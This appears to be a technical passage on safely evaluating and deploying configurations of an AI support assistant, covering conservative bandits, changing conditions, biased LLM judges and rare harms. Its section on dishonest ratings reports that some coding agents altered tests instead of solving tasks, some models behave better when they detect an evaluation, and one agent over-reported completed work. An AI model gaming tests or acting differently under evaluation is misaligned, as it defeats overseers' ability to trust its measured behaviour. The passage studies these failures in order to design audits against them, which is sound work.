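The operator should keep Conservative UCB's starting bound of zero until the log passes the checks below. Until then, the operator can still use the log to decide which alternatives to try first. The checks don't cover changes since the log was made, and an operator who looks at the results repeatedly needs a confidence sequence.

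| What to inspect | What should be true | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded probabilities of the candidate's choices | All above zero | Give the missing outcomes the lowest possible reward |
| Average weight, overall and for each type of request | Within about two standard errors of 1 | Look for unlogged choices and wrong propensities |
| Requests grouped by recorded probability | Each configuration's share matches its probability | Correct the propensities, or don't use the log for bounds |
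| Reasons for each choice | All in the log, apart from the random draw | Run about 50 randomised trials and compare |
| Effective sample size | About 250 for a margin of five points at a solve rate of 80% | Accept a wider margin or collect more data |
| Number of candidates compared on these records, including rejected ones | The bound accounts for all of them | Test the winner on fresh records |
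| Whether the system was learning during collection | It wasn't, or the bound allows for it | Use adaptive weighting or a confidence sequence |

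## When live behaviour departs from the logs, or the average hides the harm

A log can pass every check in the previous section and still mislead, because users, models or the baseline may have changed since the system recorded it. It can also mislead when nothing has changed, for example if one answer affects the customer's next request or the reward leaves out a serious harm.

### A budget earned before the change

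Suppose the new model has handled 5,000 requests and solved 85% of them, adding 5,000 × 0.09 = 450 to the safety budget. The provider then updates the model without changing its name, and its solve rate drops to 60%. Each further request reduces the budget by an average of 0.16, so the constraint still holds for about 2,800 requests. In that time the assistant solves about 560 fewer requests than the baseline would have. The constraint permits this because it applies to the total since the start.

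Conservative UCB would react sooner because it wrongly treats the 5,000 good results and the new bad ones as samples from one unchanging option. The bad results therefore also lower the value it gives to the old trials. If the budget contained nothing else, the check would first block the new model after about 1,200 bad requests, at a loss of about 230 solved requests.

The baseline can change too. Suppose the new model has taken over all traffic, and an update then raises the baseline's solve rate from 80% to 90%. The floor should rise from 76% to 85.5%, but nobody observes the baseline any more. The ledger keeps adding 0.09 per request when it should subtract 0.005, and over 10,000 requests the assistant solves 500 fewer than the improved baseline would. The adversarial method from Wu and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it assumes the baseline's reward is fixed.

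A change in the mix of requests can have the same effect without any change in the models. In the earlier example with two request types, the baseline was better on account questions and the new model on technical ones. With equal numbers of each, the new model is five points better overall. If account questions rise to 90% of traffic, it is seven points worse (81% against 88%).

A learner that distinguishes the two types can adapt. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) extends a contextual bandit's guarantee to changing traffic if the frequency of every kind of request stays within a constant factor A of some fixed reference. The shift in the example requires an A of about 2.2. No finite A covers a kind of request that used to have zero frequency, such as questions about a new product.

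### What it costs to forget

The usual remedy is to give old results less influence. Discounting multiplies the weight of each past result by γ, a number slightly below 1, every round, while a sliding window uses only the last τ rounds. Ordinary UCB weights all past results equally. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any rule whose regret grows only logarithmically under stable conditions must have regret of at least order T/log T over T rounds when conditions change abruptly.

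*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) lists settings for both remedies. For 10,000 requests and one expected change, these give a window of about 600 requests, or a discount factor of γ = 0.9975, which corresponds to a memory of roughly 400 requests. An alternative with 5% of the traffic then has only about 30 results in the window, so the standard error of its solve rate is about seven percentage points.

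This is a particular problem for a conservative bandit. Even if the new model filled the whole window and solved 85% of requests, its lower bound would be about 72% with the narrower intervals used earlier, which is below the 76% floor. Its trials would therefore never stop using the budget. The window would need to hold about 1,360 trials of the new model to lift the bound above the floor, and the learner would then react more slowly to a change.

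Experiments differ on how much forgetting older data worsens results when conditions are stable. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) uses bandits with NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between graphics processors. Discounting raised the loss of two algorithms by 0.14 and 0.16 percentage points under stable conditions. After an abrupt change, the discounted algorithms lost about 6%, while a rule that had committed permanently to one option lost 50.9%. But *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) found that the regret of discounted UCB grew linearly even in a stable environment, and called this a fundamental failure.

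The two findings are compatible because a small loss that continues in every round is also linear regret. The operator therefore needs to know how large the loss is. A loss of 0.15 percentage points would mean 15 fewer solved requests in every 10,000.

Change detection avoids this permanent loss by running a statistical test alongside the bandit and discarding old results only after an alarm. The next table assumes that an option used to solve 85% of requests, that the test gives about one false alarm in 10,000 requests, and that the operator has tuned it to the size of the drop:

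| New solve rate | Requests before the alarm | Solved requests lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 50 | 13 |
| 75% | about 270 | 27 |
| 80% | about 1,020 | 51 |

Smaller drops do more harm in total because they take much longer to notice. The test also covers only options that are in use, so the operator has to keep sending the baseline some traffic at random to monitor it after a switch. With a 5% share, the baseline handles 500 of 10,000 requests, and about 25 fewer are solved if the new model is still five percentage points better.

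The operator can also make the budget expire by applying the floor to the last 1,000 requests instead of to all requests since the start. In the first example, this would permit about 360 bad requests instead of 2,800. The learner could no longer accumulate budget for a long series of trials, since 1,000 requests could include at most 50 trials valued at zero.

Off-policy estimates also need a correction for time. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that IPS and doubly robust estimates describe how a policy would have performed in the past, which predicts the future only if conditions stay the same. Their estimator gives weight to records that share a feature with the target date, such as the day of the week, and uses a reward model for whatever the feature doesn't explain.

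If the operator wants to know how a candidate will do next weekend, and uses only weekend rounds to estimate it, 500 matched rounds spread over the week shrink to about 143, and the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.3 points. This method works for patterns that recur, but a silent model update has no earlier examples in the log, so its effect remains as bias unless the reward model happens to predict it. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026), which uses A/B-test logs to judge whether a contextual bandit is worth deploying, leaves changing conditions to future work.

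### When one choice changes the next request

A bandit treats each request as independent of earlier ones. But an agent's action can change what it sees next, and a poor answer can bring the same customer back the following day. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies how the conservative constraint works when actions have these later effects.

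Running the baseline may not restore the budget at once. Suppose a trial of the agent setting closes 100 tickets without solving them. The customers write again with more complicated problems, and the baseline solves only 60% of these requests. The floor still rises by 0.76 per request, because it is based on what the baseline would have earned if it had been used from the start. Each baseline request therefore takes 0.16 from the budget instead of adding 0.04, so the assistant falls further behind even while using the setting that the bandit rule treats as safe.

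The CUCRL2 algorithm learns a model of how actions change the situation. For every policy it has run, it subtracts an allowance in case the policy started from a bad state, which makes the check much more cautious. The number of steps on the baseline can grow in proportion to √T, whereas in the bandit case it stays constant. The proof assumes that every policy can eventually reach every state, so it doesn't cover permanent damage such as a deleted account.

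In a simulated stock-ordering problem with 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint in all 100 runs. The same learner without the constraint violated it during a significant part of the first 15,000 steps.

The problem is much easier when all episodes have the same fixed length and start in the same state. Garcelon and colleagues show that the budget then works as it does in a bandit, with each episode counting as one round. An operator can approximate this by assigning each customer one configuration and treating everything that happens with that customer as one round. If customers send four requests each, 10,000 requests become 2,500 rounds, and a 5% share covers 125 customers instead of 500 separate requests. The margin of error can be up to twice as wide, but the reward now includes whether the customer comes back the next day.

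Estimates for single steps have the same weakness. Suppose the old agent always read the refund policy before answering and, according to the log, a new answering prompt works well in that situation. If the operator also changes the search prompt and the agent stops reading the policy, the agent will use the answering prompt in situations that the log never contained, so two changes that each looked good in the log can do badly together.

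### When the score rises and the outcome falls

A language-model judge can favour answers that only sound right. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of the baseline's wrong ones. The baseline solves 80% of requests, so its judged rate is 78%. A candidate solves only 70%, but its answers sound more confident, and the judge accepts 60% of its wrong ones. Its judged rate is 84.5%.

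A conservative bandit that uses the judge's verdict as its reward would add about 0.10 to the budget for each request this candidate handles, when the true change is −0.06. After 1,000 requests, the ledger would show a surplus of 104 while the assistant was 60 solved requests below its floor. Live results can correct an error caused by an unlucky log, but they can't correct this one because the same judge scores them. Click rates fail in the same way when a misleading answer attracts clicks.

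Completion reports aren't reliable either. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs of coding agents in which one model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its submissions passed an external check.

Human checks of the judge help only if they cover the candidate's answers. In the example, people who checked only the baseline's answers would find that the judge scores two points too low. Adding two points to the candidate's score gives 86.5%, even further from the true 70%.

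Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, offer a remedy for this kind of shift. Their method takes human grades for an old model's answers, ungraded answers from a new model, and a judge's scores for both:

Estimate = average judge score on the new answers + Σ wᵢ · (human grade − judge score) on the old answers

The method represents each answer and its prompt as one list of numbers that reflects their meaning. It chooses weights wᵢ that make the old answers resemble the new ones as closely as possible on those numbers. If the old model occasionally gave confident wrong answers, those would count more. The method doesn't need the probability of each answer, which becomes useless for long texts.

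The experiments estimated how often people prefer a model's answer to an opponent's. The table shows the average error in percentage points when several small models acted as judges, with one large judge for comparison:

| Model being evaluated | OTROPE | Same correction, equal weights | DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.0 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
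| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 13.9 | 15.9 |

These models are old, and the errors are still large compared with the five points that separate the new model from the baseline. OTROPE also assumes that the prompts come from the same distribution, that the same people would grade both models, and that the old answers cover the range of the new ones. It therefore does not correct for a change in users or their standards. It handles only single answers, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. Its theorems describe convergence as the samples grow, but a safety budget requires a lower bound for the sample at hand.

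### One disaster in 10,000 requests

Suppose the new model solves 85% of requests but wrongly deletes a customer's records once in 10,000 requests, and the reward counts this as an ordinary failure. With μ₀ = 0.80 and α = 0.05, each request still adds an average of 0.09 to the budget. After 10,000 requests, the assistant is on average 900 solved requests above its floor and has deleted one customer's records.

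The operator could give the disaster a very low score, but this would greatly slow learning. The disaster would have to count as much as 900 solved requests to bring the option's mean down to the floor. If a single request can score −900, Conservative UCB must allow for an untested option scoring that low every time, so it would have to serve about 22,500 baseline requests before the first trial. The confidence intervals would also be about 900 times as wide, so the learner would need about 810,000 times as many trials for the same precision.

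A small number of trials is unlikely to reveal rare deletions. If the new model causes a deletion in one of every 10,000 trials on average, a log of 500 trials will contain none 95% of the time, and a log of 10,000 will contain none 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 trials without a deletion.

A stricter minimum reward doesn't help. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) and *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) use per-round constraints, and the new model meets them because its mean is 85%. Under the constraint on realized rewards from Du and colleagues, the deletion would count as one failed request.

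A risk measure such as conditional value at risk is based only on the worst outcomes, for instance the average of the worst 1%. With rewards of 0 and 1, that average is zero for both the baseline and the new model. If a deletion scores −900, the new model's average falls to −9, clearly different from the baseline's. But an operator can calculate this only if they already know how often deletions occur.

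Separate limits on harm are more useful. *Safety by Design* (2026) keeps a measured cost below a threshold with high probability while the learner maximises reward. The threshold applies to the cost that actually occurs, and the method accounts for actions that increase both the average cost and its fluctuations. Raising an agent's refund limit is one such action, because it increases the size of both the typical payout and the worst mistake.

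*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes an exploring policy with the baseline so that several separate constraints hold in every episode. Mixing lowers the chance of harm in each episode, but the exploring policy can still cause harm.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that when harm is irreversible, a learner can't find out which actions are catastrophic by trying them. The simplest solution is to specify those actions in advance. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) likewise argues that a cumulative budget may not be enough and that the system must rule out some actions in certain states.

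For the support assistant, this means removing the permission to delete records and sending deletion requests to a person. If 2% of requests need a deletion, the new model's solve rate falls by at most two points, to 83%, still above the baseline. The prohibition works from the first request and requires no estimate of the disaster rate, but it covers only harms somebody has anticipated.

### Dishonest ratings and behaviour under test

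Off-policy evaluation assumes that a recorded reward measures the same thing as a future one. This assumption can fail when people submit false ratings, or when an agent with access to its own scoring code changes its score. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that coordinated votes can move a model up a public ranking, and that some coding agents have altered tests instead of solving the task.

Importance weights make such manipulation easier. If the logging system sent 1% of requests to a candidate, each of its results has a weight of 100. Changing one failure to a success then raises the IPS estimate from 10,000 records by a full percentage point, so five false ratings are enough to imitate the new model's advantage. The confidence bound doesn't account for false ratings, because it covers only random error. An operator can check a random sample of ratings against something the customer can't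 easily fake, such as whether the refund arrived.

Tests from the same two years also show that some language models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and behave differently when they do. This is a particular problem for re-execution, because old dates, simulated tools and customers who never reply can reveal that a request is a replay. If a model follows the refund rules in 99% of replays but only 90% of live conversations, replaying a million more requests would make the 99% estimate more precise without revealing the lower live rate.

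Random live trials don't have this weakness if the operator selects answers for inspection afterwards, because the model then has no information about which requests somebody will check. The inspection still has to cover the agent's actions, since a polite final message may follow a forbidden tool call.

### Checking offline evidence with a few live trials

In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) asked when an operator should stop relying on a simulator built from old data. Their answer depends on where live behaviour has changed since the data was collected. If the change affects an action that the current policy never takes, normal operation can't reveal it, however often the operator updates the simulator.

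Suppose the support assistant's router solved 60% of requests in spring, and the operator stopped using it. An update has since raised its solve rate to 85%. About 20 random trials would have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing had changed, those trials would leave about four more requests unsolved. Parikh and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when the untried action is worse and nothing has changed, so limiting the loss also limits the chance of discovering an improvement.

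They compared several strategies in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. The table shows results for expensive stocking mistakes, relative to a policy that never updated its simulator:

| Strategy | Widespread change in demand, hidden from ordinary sales data | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Update from ordinary sales data only | +51% | reference for the experiments |
| Small randomised experiments with a loss budget | +72% | usually about 2 points below updating |
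| Discounted UCB on all machines | +35% | 16 to 30% loss |
| Thompson sampling on all machines | +50% | 87 to 96% loss |

The gains are medians over five speeds of change. When mistakes did little harm, no strategy gained more than about 3%, so experiments were hardly worthwhile. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run an experiment and for predicting the loss from it, but choosing the tests at random worked as well as using the simulator's ranking. The budget limits the loss predicted by the simulator, so the real loss can be higher if the simulator is wrong about the tested actions.

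Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a model that predicts test results can be almost perfectly accurate overall and still select the worst candidate, because selection favours whichever candidate the model overestimates most. In one of their tests, two models of the same type each overestimated about 25% of randomly chosen candidates. When each was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, one never seriously overestimated its pick and the other always did.

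They therefore recommend auditing the winners:

1. Draw a set of candidates as in normal use.
2. Let the prediction model choose the best one.
3. Measure the true performance of that winner.
4. Repeat, and count how often the winner disappoints.

After about 300 rounds without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Checking random candidates instead can take more evaluations as the number of candidates in each set grows. The model's predictions may guide what to test next, but only real measurements count as proof. This supports the earlier rule that scores from re-execution can screen candidates but can't raise a lower bound in the safety budget.

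The savings depend on the task. When Ma and Zhao searched a large collection of neural-network designs for one in the top 1%, audited screening cut the number of real evaluations by a factor of 14 over a campaign of 100 designs, counting those used for the audit and the training data. They also show mathematically that for a fixed list of unrelated options, predictions can't reduce the number of evaluations needed for proof. An operator with five configurations is close to the fixed-list case, while one who generates hundreds of prompts is closer to the neural-network search.

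Even then, the full audit suits human grading better than live trials. Each evaluation in their experiments was a training result they could look up, but measuring a prompt's live solve rate takes hundreds of requests. At 500 requests per winner, 120 rounds would take 60,000 requests. An operator with 10,000 requests can audit one winner with 200 random live trials, which give a standard error of about 2.8 points. If replay predicted 90% and the true rate is 80%, the audit would probably detect the gap, which is about 3.5 standard errors.

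A small audit can give a misleading estimate of how well the judge catches rare faults. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The operator can include more suspected failures in the sample, but then has to weight the results back to their normal frequencies.

An audit result also stops being valid when the model or the conditions change. Ma and Zhao tested this by moving their prediction models to two different image-recognition tasks. New audits, each using 120 evaluations, renewed 24 certificates, all of which held. A judge's own scores can't be used to renew its certificate, because if the judge has become too lenient, its scores would wrongly support renewal.
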